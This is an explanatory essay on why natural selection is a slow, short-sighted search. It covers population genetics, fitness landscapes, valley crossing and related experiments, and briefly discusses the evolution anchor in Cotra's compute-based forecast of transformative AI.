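# Why evolution is a slow and short-sighted search, and how far engineered optimizers escape its limits

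## What kind of search is evolution, and what are its three handicaps?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed the idea in 1858 to explain why living things fit their surroundings so well. In the 1920s and early 1930s, R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright turned it into a mathematical theory, population genetics, which biologists still use.

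We can also describe natural selection as a search, a procedure that generates candidates, tests them and uses the results to determine which candidates come next. The candidates are genotypes, the complete sets of genetic instructions that organisms carry. New ones arise by mutation, when a cell miscopies its DNA, and in sexual species also by the reshuffling of the parents' genes. The test is whether an organism with a given genotype survives to reproduce, and how many young it has. A variant spreads because its carriers leave more copies of it, and no step in the process compares two designs or represents a better one.

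### Why most improvements disappear

The score in this test is fitness, which Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) define in *The Wisdom of Nature* as the expected lifetime number of surviving offspring. Only fitness relative to the rest of the population matters. An animal that raises two young does well if its neighbours raise one, but badly if they raise three. Bostrom and Sandberg note that this simple count sometimes misleads, because a gene can also spread by helping its carrier's relatives or by getting into more than half of its carrier's eggs or sperm. The simple count is enough for judging how good a search evolution is.

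Biologists measure a variant's advantage by its selection coefficient, s. A variant with s = 0.03 leaves 3% more offspring than the version it competes with. Variants with positive s tend to become more common and those with negative s tend to become rarer, at a speed set by the size of s. A variant has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

A mutation with a positive s can still be lost. It starts out in one individual, which may freeze, starve or simply have no young, however good its genes are. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* divides the spread of a beneficial mutation into two phases. While the mutation is rare, chance dominates and often eliminates it, but once it is common enough its rise is nearly predictable, so almost all the risk of loss is in the early phase.

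Fisher worked out how large that danger is in 1922. As *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains, he saw that the carriers of a very rare mutation hardly ever meet one another, so that one can follow their family tree as if the rest of the population were not there. Suppose that each carrier leaves a random number of carriers, on average 1 + s, and that this number follows the Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent chance events). Call P the chance that the family never dies out. The family dies out only if the line of every single child does, which gives

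1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P)

For small s and P, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves sP = P²/2, so P is about 2s.

A beneficial mutation's chance of fixation is about twice its advantage, a rule called Haldane's formula. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance, so it is lost about 94% of the time. With a 0.1% advantage the chance is one in 500, so the same mutation must arise about 500 times, on average, before one copy takes hold. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version for a large population of constant size: 2s/ρ², where s is the advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is close to 1 in the standard model of population genetics, but it is larger where a few lucky individuals produce most of the young. At a variance of 4, a mutation with a 3% advantage reaches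 fixation only 1.5% of the time.

### Peaks and valleys

Some improvements never get even this small chance, because each of the changes they require is harmful on its own. Wright gave biologists the standard picture of this problem at a genetics congress in 1932. Most of his audience found his mathematics difficult, so he described a landscape of fitness peaks separated by maladaptive valleys, a metaphor that Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, calls influential. A fitness landscape maps every possible genotype to its fitness, with neighbouring genotypes one mutation apart and higher ground representing higher fitness.

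Suppose a beetle's jaw depends on two genes, each with an old and a new version, which gives a small fitness landscape of four points. The new version of one gene lengthens the jaw, and the new version of the other thickens the muscle that closes it. The old beetle, with its short jaw and thin muscle, has a fitness of 1.00. A beetle with a long jaw and thin muscle has a fitness of 0.98, because its jaw closes too weakly to hold prey. A beetle with a short jaw and thick muscle has 0.97, because the extra muscle uses food without any benefit. A beetle with both changes can crack snails and has a fitness of 1.10.

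These four genotypes form a square, with the old beetle and the snail-cracker at opposite corners. The old beetle sits on a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse though some larger change would make it better. The two half-changed beetles are the fitness valley. Selection removes long jaws or thick muscles whenever either arises alone, so the population stays about 9% below the fitness the same two genes could give it. If thick muscles alone had a fitness of 1.01, perhaps because they also helped in fights, they could spread first and long jaws afterwards, even though the snail-cracker's own fitness would be unchanged.

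Real landscapes are far larger. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each could change into any of three others, so a human genotype has around nine billion neighbours one letter away. The number of possible genomes of that length has 1.8 billion digits. No process could test more than a tiny fraction of them, and evolution tests only those close to something already alive. Biologists have argued since Wright's time over whether a landscape with so many directions leaves populations stuck as often as the beetle's square suggests.

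### Three handicaps

Compared with what a human designer can do, this search has three handicaps.

Every intermediate between one design and another must be an organism that survives and reproduces in competition with others, so evolution cannot build half an organ separately and finish it later.

Evolution tests variants slowly because selection acts on them only through births and deaths. One round of the search lasts about a generation time, the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

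Evolution has no foresight. Mutations do not arise because they will be useful later, and selection does not keep them for that reason. Evolution also stores no earlier versions that it could return to if a line of development turned out badly.

Evolution in the wild has all three handicaps at once, but a population can escape one and still have another. Bacteria in a laboratory, for example, have very fast tests. In *The evolutionary mechanism of non-carbapenemase carbapenem-resistant phenotypes in Klebsiella spp*, a study of antibiotic resistance, researchers diluted a culture a thousandfold into fresh broth every day. Cells must double about ten times to grow back a thousandfold, so the culture went through ten generations a day. That is some 3,650 generations a year, which would take humans roughly 100,000 years. Yet every cell still has to live and divide, so a mutation that cripples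 a cell is quickly lost, even if it might have led to something useful.

Livestock breeding is slow but has foresight. Since the late 1700s, as Nautilus recounts, farmers have commonly bred only the animals that gave much milk or put on muscle quickly. A breeder has a goal and can mate two mediocre animals in the hope of better grandchildren, but must still wait for each calf to grow up before measuring its milk. A search could also be slow and blind without needing viable intermediates. For example, someone could rearrange a clock's parts at random on paper, occasionally build one of the drawings, and test for a year how well it keeps time.

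An engineer might escape one handicap and keep the others, so we have to consider each handicap separately to judge engineered search as a whole.

### What evolution could not have made

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) group much the same limits differently in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, which discusses improving the human body. They ask why, if a proposed enhancement is such a good idea, we have not already evolved it. One legitimate answer is that evolution was unable to produce it, and they divide this "evolutionary incapacity" into three classes.

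Fundamental inability covers traits that no organism could produce. Living tissue does not make diamond or solid metal, which explains why no animal has diamond teeth or titanium bones. High-performance silicon chips in the brain are another example. But if evolution could have achieved the same effect by some other means, we still have to explain why it did not.

Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes an organism less fit even though a larger change would make it fitter. One proposed example is the appendix, which easily becomes infected and, before surgery and antibiotics, often killed. A smaller appendix becomes infected more often, so evolution may not be able to remove it without first making it worse. This explanation is only a possibility, and the appendix does have some immune function. HbC, a variant of the haemoglobin gene, is a clearer example.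 Two copies reportedly protect against malaria without causing sickle-cell anaemia, but one copy paired with either of the more common versions lowers fitness. While HbC is rare, nearly all its carriers have only one copy, so it lowers their fitness and stays rare.

Lags are improvements that evolution can reach but has not yet had time to find or spread. The ability to digest milk as an adult has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35% of the world's adults have it. Weak advantages take even longer to spread. A variant with a 0.1% advantage needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

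Of these classes, lags come mostly from the slow test. Local optima result from two handicaps together. Intermediates must be viable, which creates the valley, and evolution cannot look ahead, which makes the valley a barrier. Bostrom and colleagues make the second point by noting that a human engineer can start from the goal, work backwards to the full set of changes and make them all at once. The handicaps explain fundamental inability least well. Diamond teeth are missing because flesh cannot build them, and a cleverer search through the same materials would not find them either.

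Bostrom and colleagues' classes match the three handicaps imperfectly in other ways too. They point out that the classes overlap, since a trait may be late because a fitness valley stood in its way. Some of their examples of local optima, such as the peacock's tail, don't involve any of the three handicaps. Competition within the species maintains the tail. The species would probably do better if males advertised their health with less extravagant displays, but a male who alone had a small tail would find no mate.

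### Why AI forecasters count worms

The efficiency of evolution became a practical question in AI forecasting in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it. She measured computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

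Nobody knew the amount, so she used benchmarks from biology. The smallest was the computation that one human brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest, the evolution anchor, was the computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. She made a rough estimate of it by multiplying the time since neurons appeared, some 600 million years or about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all animals performed per second. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals the size of nematodes (tiny worms) were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system that performed about 10,000 FLOP per second, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Today's seven billion humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, perform slightly less than that in total. Multiplying the time by the worms' total gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

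Cotra's report puts this anchor at 10⁴¹. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts it at 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times higher, and gives no derivation. Cotra's figure is also rough, since she wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other, and the nematode population alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

She gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast. She gave 80% to hypotheses that required less computation, and 10% to the possibility that training would take more than any of her anchors allowed. Her forecast therefore already left open whether the evolution anchor was an upper limit.

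The anchor assumes that human-designed methods are about as efficient as natural selection, which Cotra herself doubted. The training run that used the most computation in 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP, which she estimated was less than one second's worth of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The comparison favors engineered methods, because AlphaStar had to learn only one game and began by imitating recorded human play, but the gap is enormous. Cotra also suggested that engineers could save computation by using smaller populations and by designing tests of fitness that are less noisy than those in nature. Natural population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search needs.

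Neither saving comes from escaping evolution's three handicaps, which are that every intermediate form must be viable, each test takes a lifetime, and the search has no foresight. If engineers also escape these handicaps, they should be able to search far better than evolution did, and 10⁴¹ FLOP could be a large overestimate of the compute they need.

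## What does it rule out that every intermediate organism must survive?

Every intermediate between two designs must be a living organism, so evolution cannot use most of the routes from one design to the other. It can often still reach the better design by one of the remaining routes. How many routes remain depends on what we require of an intermediate.

The strict version of the constraint requires every change to be an improvement. Biologists call such a series of changes an adaptive walk. One mutation raises fitness and spreads through the whole population, then another does the same, until the population reaches a local optimum. This describes evolution well when mutations are rare and selection is strong, because a harmful mutation then almost never spreads through the whole population.

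An intermediate can be no better than its parent, or even somewhat worse, as long as it develops, survives and reproduces well enough for its lineage to last until the next change arises. The beetle with a long jaw and a thin muscle, for example, had a fitness of 0.98. If each such beetle leaves an average of 0.98 others like itself, the line founded by one mutant will average 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + …, or 50 beetles in total, before it dies out. Any of them could have offspring that also carry the thick muscle. A mutation that kills the embryo leaves no descendants in which the next change could arise.

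Most experiments apply the strict version anyway, because it is much easier to measure whether a mutation raises or lowers fitness than how long a doomed lineage would last.

### From WORD to GENE

In 1969 Frank Salisbury argued that natural selection could not have found the proteins that living things use. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of proteins that could have existed since life began. Salisbury reasoned that if only a few of these sequences work, mutation would almost never produce one, and selection would have nothing to act on.

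Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied with a word game he had first used in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962). The player must turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word on the way must be a real one. For example, WORD becomes GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. Words stand for proteins and letters for amino acids, and the rule that every word must be real stands for the requirement that every intermediate protein must work.

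The game also shows how much the order of changes matters. The four letters can be changed in 24 different orders, but with everyday English words, only Maynard Smith's works. The D has to change first, because GORD, WERD and WOND are not words. WORE can then become WERE, but the next change would produce GERE or WENE, neither of which is a word. A player who reaches WERE has to undo a step.

Maynard Smith pictured all possible proteins as a space in which two are neighbours if they differ by one amino acid. Evolution can travel through this space if the working proteins form a connected network. Let N be the number of neighbours that a working protein has, and f the fraction of them that work at least as well as it does in some environment. The condition for a network is then

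fN > 1

so that on average there is more than one way onward from each working protein. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, since each position could hold any of 19 others. The genetic code lets single mutations reach only about 1,000 of these, so f has to exceed roughly one in a thousand.

Salisbury's enormous number matters much less on this view, because evolution searches only near proteins that already work. Working proteins can be common there even if they are extremely rare among all possible proteins. Maynard Smith compared them to four-letter words, most of which can be linked by changing one letter at a time with a real word at each step, rather than eight-letter words, which form small isolated groups. He accepted that some proteins might be isolated too. He also accepted that two mutations might occasionally arise together and skip an intermediate that doesn't work,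 but thought such double mutations too rare to matter.

Laboratories can now measure such neighbourhoods. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports the fitness of a large set of variants of one protein that differ from the natural version at up to four positions. About 20% of them had a fitness of zero. The natural version ranked in the top 2.4%, so about one variant in forty did better, far more than one in a thousand. The comparison is rough, because many of these variants are several steps away from the natural protein and other positions may tolerate change less well. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that working proteins are almost unique.

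### Eighteen orders out of 120

A connected network may still have few usable paths. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) counted them for a real enzyme in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*. Many bacteria resist penicillin and related drugs with beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drug molecules apart. Five mutations in the gene for one version of this enzyme together greatly raise resistance to cefotaxime, a later relative of penicillin. Weinreich and colleagues put the increase at about 100,000-fold, though their own measurements give about 47,000-fold. Four of the mutations each replace an amino acid. The fifth lies outside the protein-coding part of the gene and makes the cell produce about 2.5 times as much of the enzyme.

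Five mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each mutation is either present or absent, so these orders pass through only 32 genotypes, and the researchers could build them all. They put each version of the gene into the gut bacterium *E. coli* and measured the concentration of cefotaxime needed to stop the bacteria growing. They counted an order as open to selection only if each of its five steps raised resistance.

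Natural selection could follow only 18 of the 120 possible orders of the five mutations. Three of the mutations do not raise resistance when they come first, which rules out the 72 orders that begin with one of them. Another 30 fail at a later step. Four of the five mutations fail to raise resistance in some combinations, and three of those significantly lower it in at least one. When a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another, biologists call this sign epistasis.

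Part of the explanation is how the mutations affect the enzyme's stability. The mutation G238S, which replaces the amino acid at position 238, makes the enzyme much better at breaking down cefotaxime, but also less stable and more likely to clump. Another, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable and slightly less active. Alone, M182T doesn't help, because the original enzyme is already stable enough. When G238S is already present, M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 micrograms of drug per millilitre.

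If every helpful mutation is equally likely to spread next, the most likely order starts with G238S and raises resistance from 0.088 to 1.4, 360, 2,100, 2,900 and 4,100 micrograms per millilitre. Four of the 18 open orders would then account for half of all outcomes. That number falls to two if mutations with larger effects are more likely to spread, which seems realistic. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that a protein's evolution, if replayed, might go much the same way each time.

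A population can still reach the best version, because each of the other 31 genotypes has at least one mutation that improves it. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and no population can get stuck below it. Here the constraint determines the order in which mutations accumulate but not the final result.

The count depends on the strict rule. If we allow neutral steps and double mutations, the number of possible paths rises to about 4,800, though evolution still tends to repeat itself. Weinreich and colleagues also left out selection by other antibiotics, the exchange of genes between bacteria, and all mutations except these five. A wider choice of mutations creates detours, in which a population gains a mutation and later loses it, or passes through a third amino acid on the way from one to another. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports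 that detours help adaptation, but a few paths still accounted for most of the probability in the parts of that landscape where the researchers compared them. Beta-lactamase does not seem to be unusual, since at most 29% of the paths were open when Weinreich and colleagues applied their method to published data on another enzyme.

### An eye in 1,829 steps

The eye is the standard example of an organ that looks impossible to build in stages. *The computational complexity of progress*, a blog post on evolution as a search, notes that an optic nerve and an eyeball each do little without the other.

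Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, described a sequence in which every step improves vision. It starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below. The patch sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The mouth of the cup then narrows, which sharpens the image as in a pinhole camera. Finally, the clear material in the opening becomes denser in protein until it bends light and acts as a lens. Nilsson and Pelger calculated how much detail the eye could detect at each stage and accepted only changes that increased it.

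They measured the distance in steps, each changing one length, width or protein density by 1%. The complete route takes 1,829 steps, which together are equivalent to making one part about 80 million times longer (1.01^1,829).

To convert steps into generations, they estimated how fast selection changes a trait. They assumed that half of the variation in a trait is inherited, that its standard deviation is 1% of its average, and that successful parents differ from the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Multiplying these gives the change per generation, 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%. At this speed a 1% step takes about 200 generations, and the whole eye takes about 364,000. For small sea animals with one generation a year, that is less than a thousandth of the 600 million years since neurons appeared.

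These rates are pessimistic, because selection is often stronger. The model is also pessimistic in making the changes one after another, when several could happen at once. It is generous in assuming that selection always favours a sharper image, that the necessary variation never runs out, and that the starting patch already has working receptors and pigment. A sharper image is also useless to an animal that cannot process it. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, which lets users change the model's inputs, supports the estimate in preliminary analyses. But its developers point out that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye, without the nerve circuits behind it.

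Nilsson and Pelger's work on the eye is a theoretical model, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* notes, though people often describe it as a computer simulation in which an eye evolved. They chose the route themselves and calculated how long selection would take to follow it, so the result does not show how likely blind mutation is to find such a route. It does show that simple optics does not make a fitness valley unavoidable in the evolution of an eye. Living animals support this, since limpets survive with open-cup eyes and the nautilus with a pinhole eye that has no lens.

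### Marks on the body

An eye can evolve through a series of changes that each improve fitness, but many better designs cannot be reached this way, and some bodies seem to show evidence of this.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx (voice box), branches off a larger nerve that runs from the brain past the larynx and into the chest. On the left side, the branch loops under the aorta, the body's main artery, and climbs back up the neck to the larynx. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs almost straight from the brain to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries that serve them. As necks grew longer and hearts moved further back, the artery pulled the nerve with it.

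At every stage, a slightly longer nerve did almost no harm. A direct nerve would have to pass on the other side of the artery, and no nerve can pass halfway through an artery. A small minority of people do have a direct nerve on the right side, but only because the artery that normally holds the nerve down developed abnormally. So people can live with the short route, but the known way to it requires a change in the major blood vessels.

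The vertebrate retina is a more disputed example. Its light receptors lie at the back, so light has to cross several layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibres run over the front and leave through a hole, which causes the blind spot. Octopuses have their receptors in front and no blind spot. *The computational complexity of progress* calls our retina inside-out and treats it as an odd result of a winding evolutionary path. A reader replied that the vertebrate arrangement is, if anything, better.

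The backward arrangement of the vertebrate retina has some advantages. The receptors sit directly against a layer of cells that renews their light-sensitive pigment, with a rich blood supply behind it. Long cells that span the retina help guide light through the layers in front of the receptors, and at the point of sharpest vision in the human eye those layers are pushed aside. The blind spot does little harm, since each eye covers the other's. Vertebrates may still be stuck with this arrangement, because nobody knows a series of small changes that would turn a retina around without a stage at which the animal saw badly. But a species can be stuck with a good design, so the retina is poor evidence that the need for every intermediate to survive makes bodies worse.

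The appendix is even weaker evidence. It may survive because a smaller one is infected more often, but Bostrom and colleagues only presume that people with genes for a small appendix had lower fitness. They also describe the appendix as the remnant of a larger pouch, so it has already shrunk. Their argument therefore works only if shrinking was harmless or useful down to about the present size and dangerous below it. And if the appendix's immune function is valuable enough, evolution has not failed by keeping it.

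In his 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools chosen for the job, while a tinkerer has no plan and makes whatever he can from the odds and ends lying around. One of Jacob's examples was the lung, which began as part of a fish's gullet, and he compared this to making a skirt out of an old curtain. The tinkerer comparison explains why bodies contain so many converted parts, but it doesn't imply that those parts work badly, and lungs work well.

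Richard Dawkins illustrated this constraint with aircraft design in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). The engineers who built the first jet engine could design it from scratch. Suppose they had instead been forced to turn a propeller engine into a jet by changing one screw or rivet at a time, and the aircraft had to fly better after every change. Any jet they managed to build this way would have been a very strange machine.

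Dawkins's rule that each aircraft must fly better than the last is the strict version of the constraint. Under the looser version, each aircraft would only have to fly well enough to stay in service, so it could carry a few useless parts for years if they weighed little. But the engineers still could not remove the propeller before the jet gave thrust. Organisms sometimes have an escape that the analogy lacks, because a cell can accidentally copy a gene, and the spare copy can change while the original keeps working.

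### A path too long to walk

On some landscapes, selection will not soon take a population to a nearby peak, even where an uphill route exists. Kaznatcheev (2019) showed this in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, contrary to what biologists have generally assumed. *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) sets out the argument at greater length.

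The simplest landscapes are smooth, which means that each gene has one best version whatever the others are. Each gene then needs to change at most once, so with n genes every adaptive walk reaches the peak in at most n steps. Kaznatcheev then looked at what he calls semismooth landscapes, where the best version of one gene can depend on others, but no pair of changes is like the beetle's long jaw and thick muscle, each harmful without the other. These landscapes also have a single peak, so a population can never get stuck below it, and from anywhere there is an uphill path to the peak of at most n steps.

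Even so, the population may not take the shortest route. Kaznatcheev gives an example with six genes, each with two versions written 0 and 1. The population starts at 000000 and the fitness peak is at 000011, so two mutations would be enough, and both raise fitness. But a different mutation raises fitness most at the start. If the fittest available mutant always takes over, the population reaches the peak after 14 steps, each of which raises fitness.

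Kaznatcheev's construction works for any even number of genes. With 2n genes the walk takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, so each additional pair of genes roughly doubles its length. With 120 genes it takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Even if a new mutation took over the population every second, the walk would take about five times the age of the universe. Other semismooth landscapes are just as slow to climb when the next mutation to spread is picked at random from the beneficial ones. Kaznatcheev suggests picturing a landscape as a maze in which selection responds only to the nearest turnings.

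Knowing the whole landscape would help in that maze, because it contains a shortcut, but it would not help on some landscapes with many interacting genes. Kaznatcheev proved that these contain starting points from which every uphill path to any peak is exponentially long, so no series of steps that each improve fitness can reach a peak in a reasonable time. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), an early version of this work, goes further, but it relies on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe and no one has proved. If the conjecture holds, every evolutionary process will be slow to find even a local peak on some landscapes where each gene's effect depends on just two others.

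Kaznatcheev constructed these worst cases or proved that they exist, and he says he does not claim they are common in nature. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) come closer to saying that slow landscapes are common. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, they calculate that adaptation on many landscapes takes a time that grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence. But Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, identify a large class of landscapes that many kinds of search climb quickly. In the simplest of these, the genes can be ordered so that the best version of each depends only on the genes before it. Picking improvements at random is fast on these, but always picking the largest can still take exponentially many steps.

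Evidence from real organisms is limited, because researchers can measure only small parts of a landscape. Kaznatcheev compares two yeast genes. In one, none of 981 single mutations improved on the natural version, which suggests that evolution has already reached a peak. In the other, a gene of only 72 letters, two of 207 single mutations were significantly better, and combinations of mutations showed more than 160 cases of significant sign epistasis. He proposes the second gene as a candidate for a hard landscape. But the peak could be only two steps away, and laboratory conditions may favour mutations that do no good in the wild. A long-running experiment with *E. coli* fits his theory somewhat better. The bacteria's fitness has kept rising, ever more slowly, with no sign of levelling off, as it would on a climb too long to finish. But a landscape with many small improvements still to find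 could produce the same curve for a long time.

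## Can evolution pass through worse designs to reach better ones?

A population can cross a fitness valley if a less fit mutant, such as the long-jawed beetle, has a descendant with the second mutation before its lineage dies out. The need for viable intermediates therefore slows the crossing but doesn't prevent it. How much it slows the crossing depends mostly on population size and on how much less fit the intermediate is.

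### Tunnelling through a valley

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied this problem in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* because it arises in cancer. Some tumours start only after a cell has lost both working copies of a protective gene, and losing one copy may give the cell no advantage. They modelled a population of type 0 cells, which can mutate to type 1, which can then mutate to type 2. Type 2 is the fittest, and type 1 is no fitter than type 0. The population can go from all type 0 to all type 2 without ever being all type 1, which they call a stochastic tunnel.

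We can work out how often this happens in a large asexual population, where each organism inherits all its genes from one parent. Let N be the number of organisms, μ₁ and μ₂ the chances per birth of the first and second mutations, δ the fitness cost of the intermediate, and s the advantage of the finished design. Each generation produces Nμ₁ new intermediates. Each of them founds a doomed line of 1/δ organisms on average, just as the long-jawed beetle's 2% cost gave it a line of 50. Every organism in the line has a chance μ₂ of producing a double mutant, and by Haldane's formula the double mutant's own line survives with a probability of about 2s. Multiplying these gives the number of successful crossings per generation:

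Nμ₁ × (1/δ) × μ₂ × 2s

Suppose a population of a million organisms can gain a 5% fitness advantage only through two mutations, the first of which lowers fitness by 5% on its own. If each mutation occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per generation, a new intermediate appears about once every 100 generations, and its lineage totals about 20 organisms on average before dying out. Only one such lineage in five million produces a double mutant, and nine out of ten double mutants disappear by chance. The average wait is therefore 5 billion generations, which is longer than the Earth has existed if a generation takes a year. A single mutation with the same 5% advantage would succeed Nμ × 2s times per generation, for an average wait of 1,000 generations. Crossing the valley takes δ/μ₂ times as long, where δ is the cost of the first mutation and μ₂ is the rate of the second, which is 5 million times as long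 in this example.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derived a rate of the same form from a fuller model and checked their results against 500 simulation runs at each setting. In their model a beneficial mutation survives with probability s rather than 2s, so the same example takes 10 billion generations instead of 5 billion.

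### Very small and very large populations

In large populations, doubling the population size halves the wait. Very small populations can also cross quickly, through random changes in how common a variant is, which biologists call genetic drift. In a population of 20, a mutation that lowers fitness by 5% spreads to every member 1.6% of the time, about a third as often as a mutation with no effect. The second mutation can then arise in any member. In a population of 100, the chance that the first mutation spreads to every member falls to about 5 in a million.

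With the mutation rates, cost and gain of the example, and ignoring mutations that undo the first change, the average waits are:

| Population size | Average wait (generations) | How the population crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 million | drift |
| 100 | 200 billion | drift |
| 1,000 | 5 trillion | tunnelling |
| 1 million | 5 billion | tunnelling |
| 1 billion | 5 million | tunnelling |
| 1 trillion | 5,000 | tunnelling |

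The switch comes at about 150 organisms, according to a formula in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*. Populations of intermediate size are therefore the worst at crossing valleys. A population of 20 would probably go extinct long before the 300 million generations had passed, because other harmful mutations would spread by the same kind of luck.

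At the other end of the table, a trillion bacteria are easy to find, but bacteria copy each letter of their DNA roughly a hundred times more accurately than the example assumes. Because the crossing rate depends on the product of two mutation rates, the wait would be 10,000 times longer. But many different second mutations may do the same job, and if any of 1,000 would work, the crossing would be 1,000 times faster.

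Bursts of mutation help for a similar reason, and *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* argues that tumours benefit from them. Cells that mutate ten times as fast for a tenth of the time acquire as many single mutations as cells that mutate steadily, but up to ten times as many pairs. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* calculates that differences between genetically identical organisms also speed up evolution's passage through worse designs, and learning during an animal's life may also do this.

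Weinreich and Chao (2005), in *Rapid evolutionary escape by large populations from local fitness peaks*, concluded that such escapes are probably common in nature. The best argument for this view is the number of possible pairs of mutations. A human genotype allows about nine billion single-letter changes and 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs of them, or more than four billion pairs for each single change. Suppose the fraction of pairs that give a 5% gain were only a thousandth of the fraction of single changes that do. A population would then find about as many improvements through valleys as by direct steps, even though crossing each valley takes 5 million times longer than a direct step.

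Weissman and colleagues make this point in general terms, and cite an influenza study in which pairs of changes seem to have arisen faster than single ones. But they stress that very little is known about how many pairs are useful. Two random letters in a genome will rarely affect the same trait, so the fraction of useful pairs could be far below a thousandth.

### Wright's divided species

Wright had worried about valleys since his first paper on landscapes. He feared that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak but leave innumerable higher ones out of reach, as *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) recounts. His solution, the shifting balance theory, begins with a species split into many small, partly isolated groups. Drift carries one group into a valley, and selection within the group takes it up the other side. The group is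 now fitter than its neighbours, so it sends out more migrants, which spread the new design through the whole species.

If the million organisms in the example lived in 50,000 groups of 20 that never exchanged members, the first group would cross the valley after about 500,000 generations on the table's assumptions. That is 10,000 times sooner than the undivided million.

But this requires almost complete isolation. In a group where every member carries the intermediate, an immigrant with the old design has a 5% advantage, and its descendants take over about 11% of the time. One immigrant every thousand generations would therefore undo the first step after about 9,000 generations, while the second mutation needs about 27 million generations to arrive and take hold in any one group. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* models identical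 groups that swap individuals, and finds that subdivision greatly speeds up the process only if the groups are small enough for the intermediate to spread by drift.

Migration is also the only way the new design can reach the rest of the species. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A critique of Sewall Wright's shifting balance theory of evolution*, accepted that groups can move between peaks by drift and selection under some conditions. They objected mainly to the last phase, in which the new design spreads to other groups. The barriers that keep migrants from disturbing a group while it crosses the valley often also keep the new adaptation from getting out. And if a complex adaptation has several parts that arose in different groups, it is hard to see how they would come together.

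Coyne and colleagues also argued that populations can often get from one peak to another without drift. A change in the environment, for example, can temporarily turn a valley into a slope, as when thick muscles help a beetle win fights. They found few observations that Wright's three phases explain better than ordinary selection does, and artificial selection had not worked better in divided populations than in large undivided ones. Two groups of biologists defended Wright's theory in print, and Coyne and his colleagues replied in 2000. In *Teaching Evolution*, Coyne says their critique reduced enthusiasm for the theory, though he calls this estimate biased.

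### Harmful steps in digital organisms

Biologists can rarely watch harmful mutations act as stepping stones in living populations, because most of them vanish before anybody sequences them. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) instead used digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. Programs that perform certain logical operations get more of it. The researchers let some populations evolve normally and disallowed every harmful mutation in others.

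The populations that could have harmful mutations reached significantly higher fitness in the long term. Some of these mutations let populations cross fitness valleys they could not otherwise have crossed, and helped complex functions evolve. This benefit shrank or disappeared at much higher or lower mutation rates, but it persisted with sexual recombination. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) describes how recombination can help a crossing by combining mutations from different parents or hinder it by separating them.

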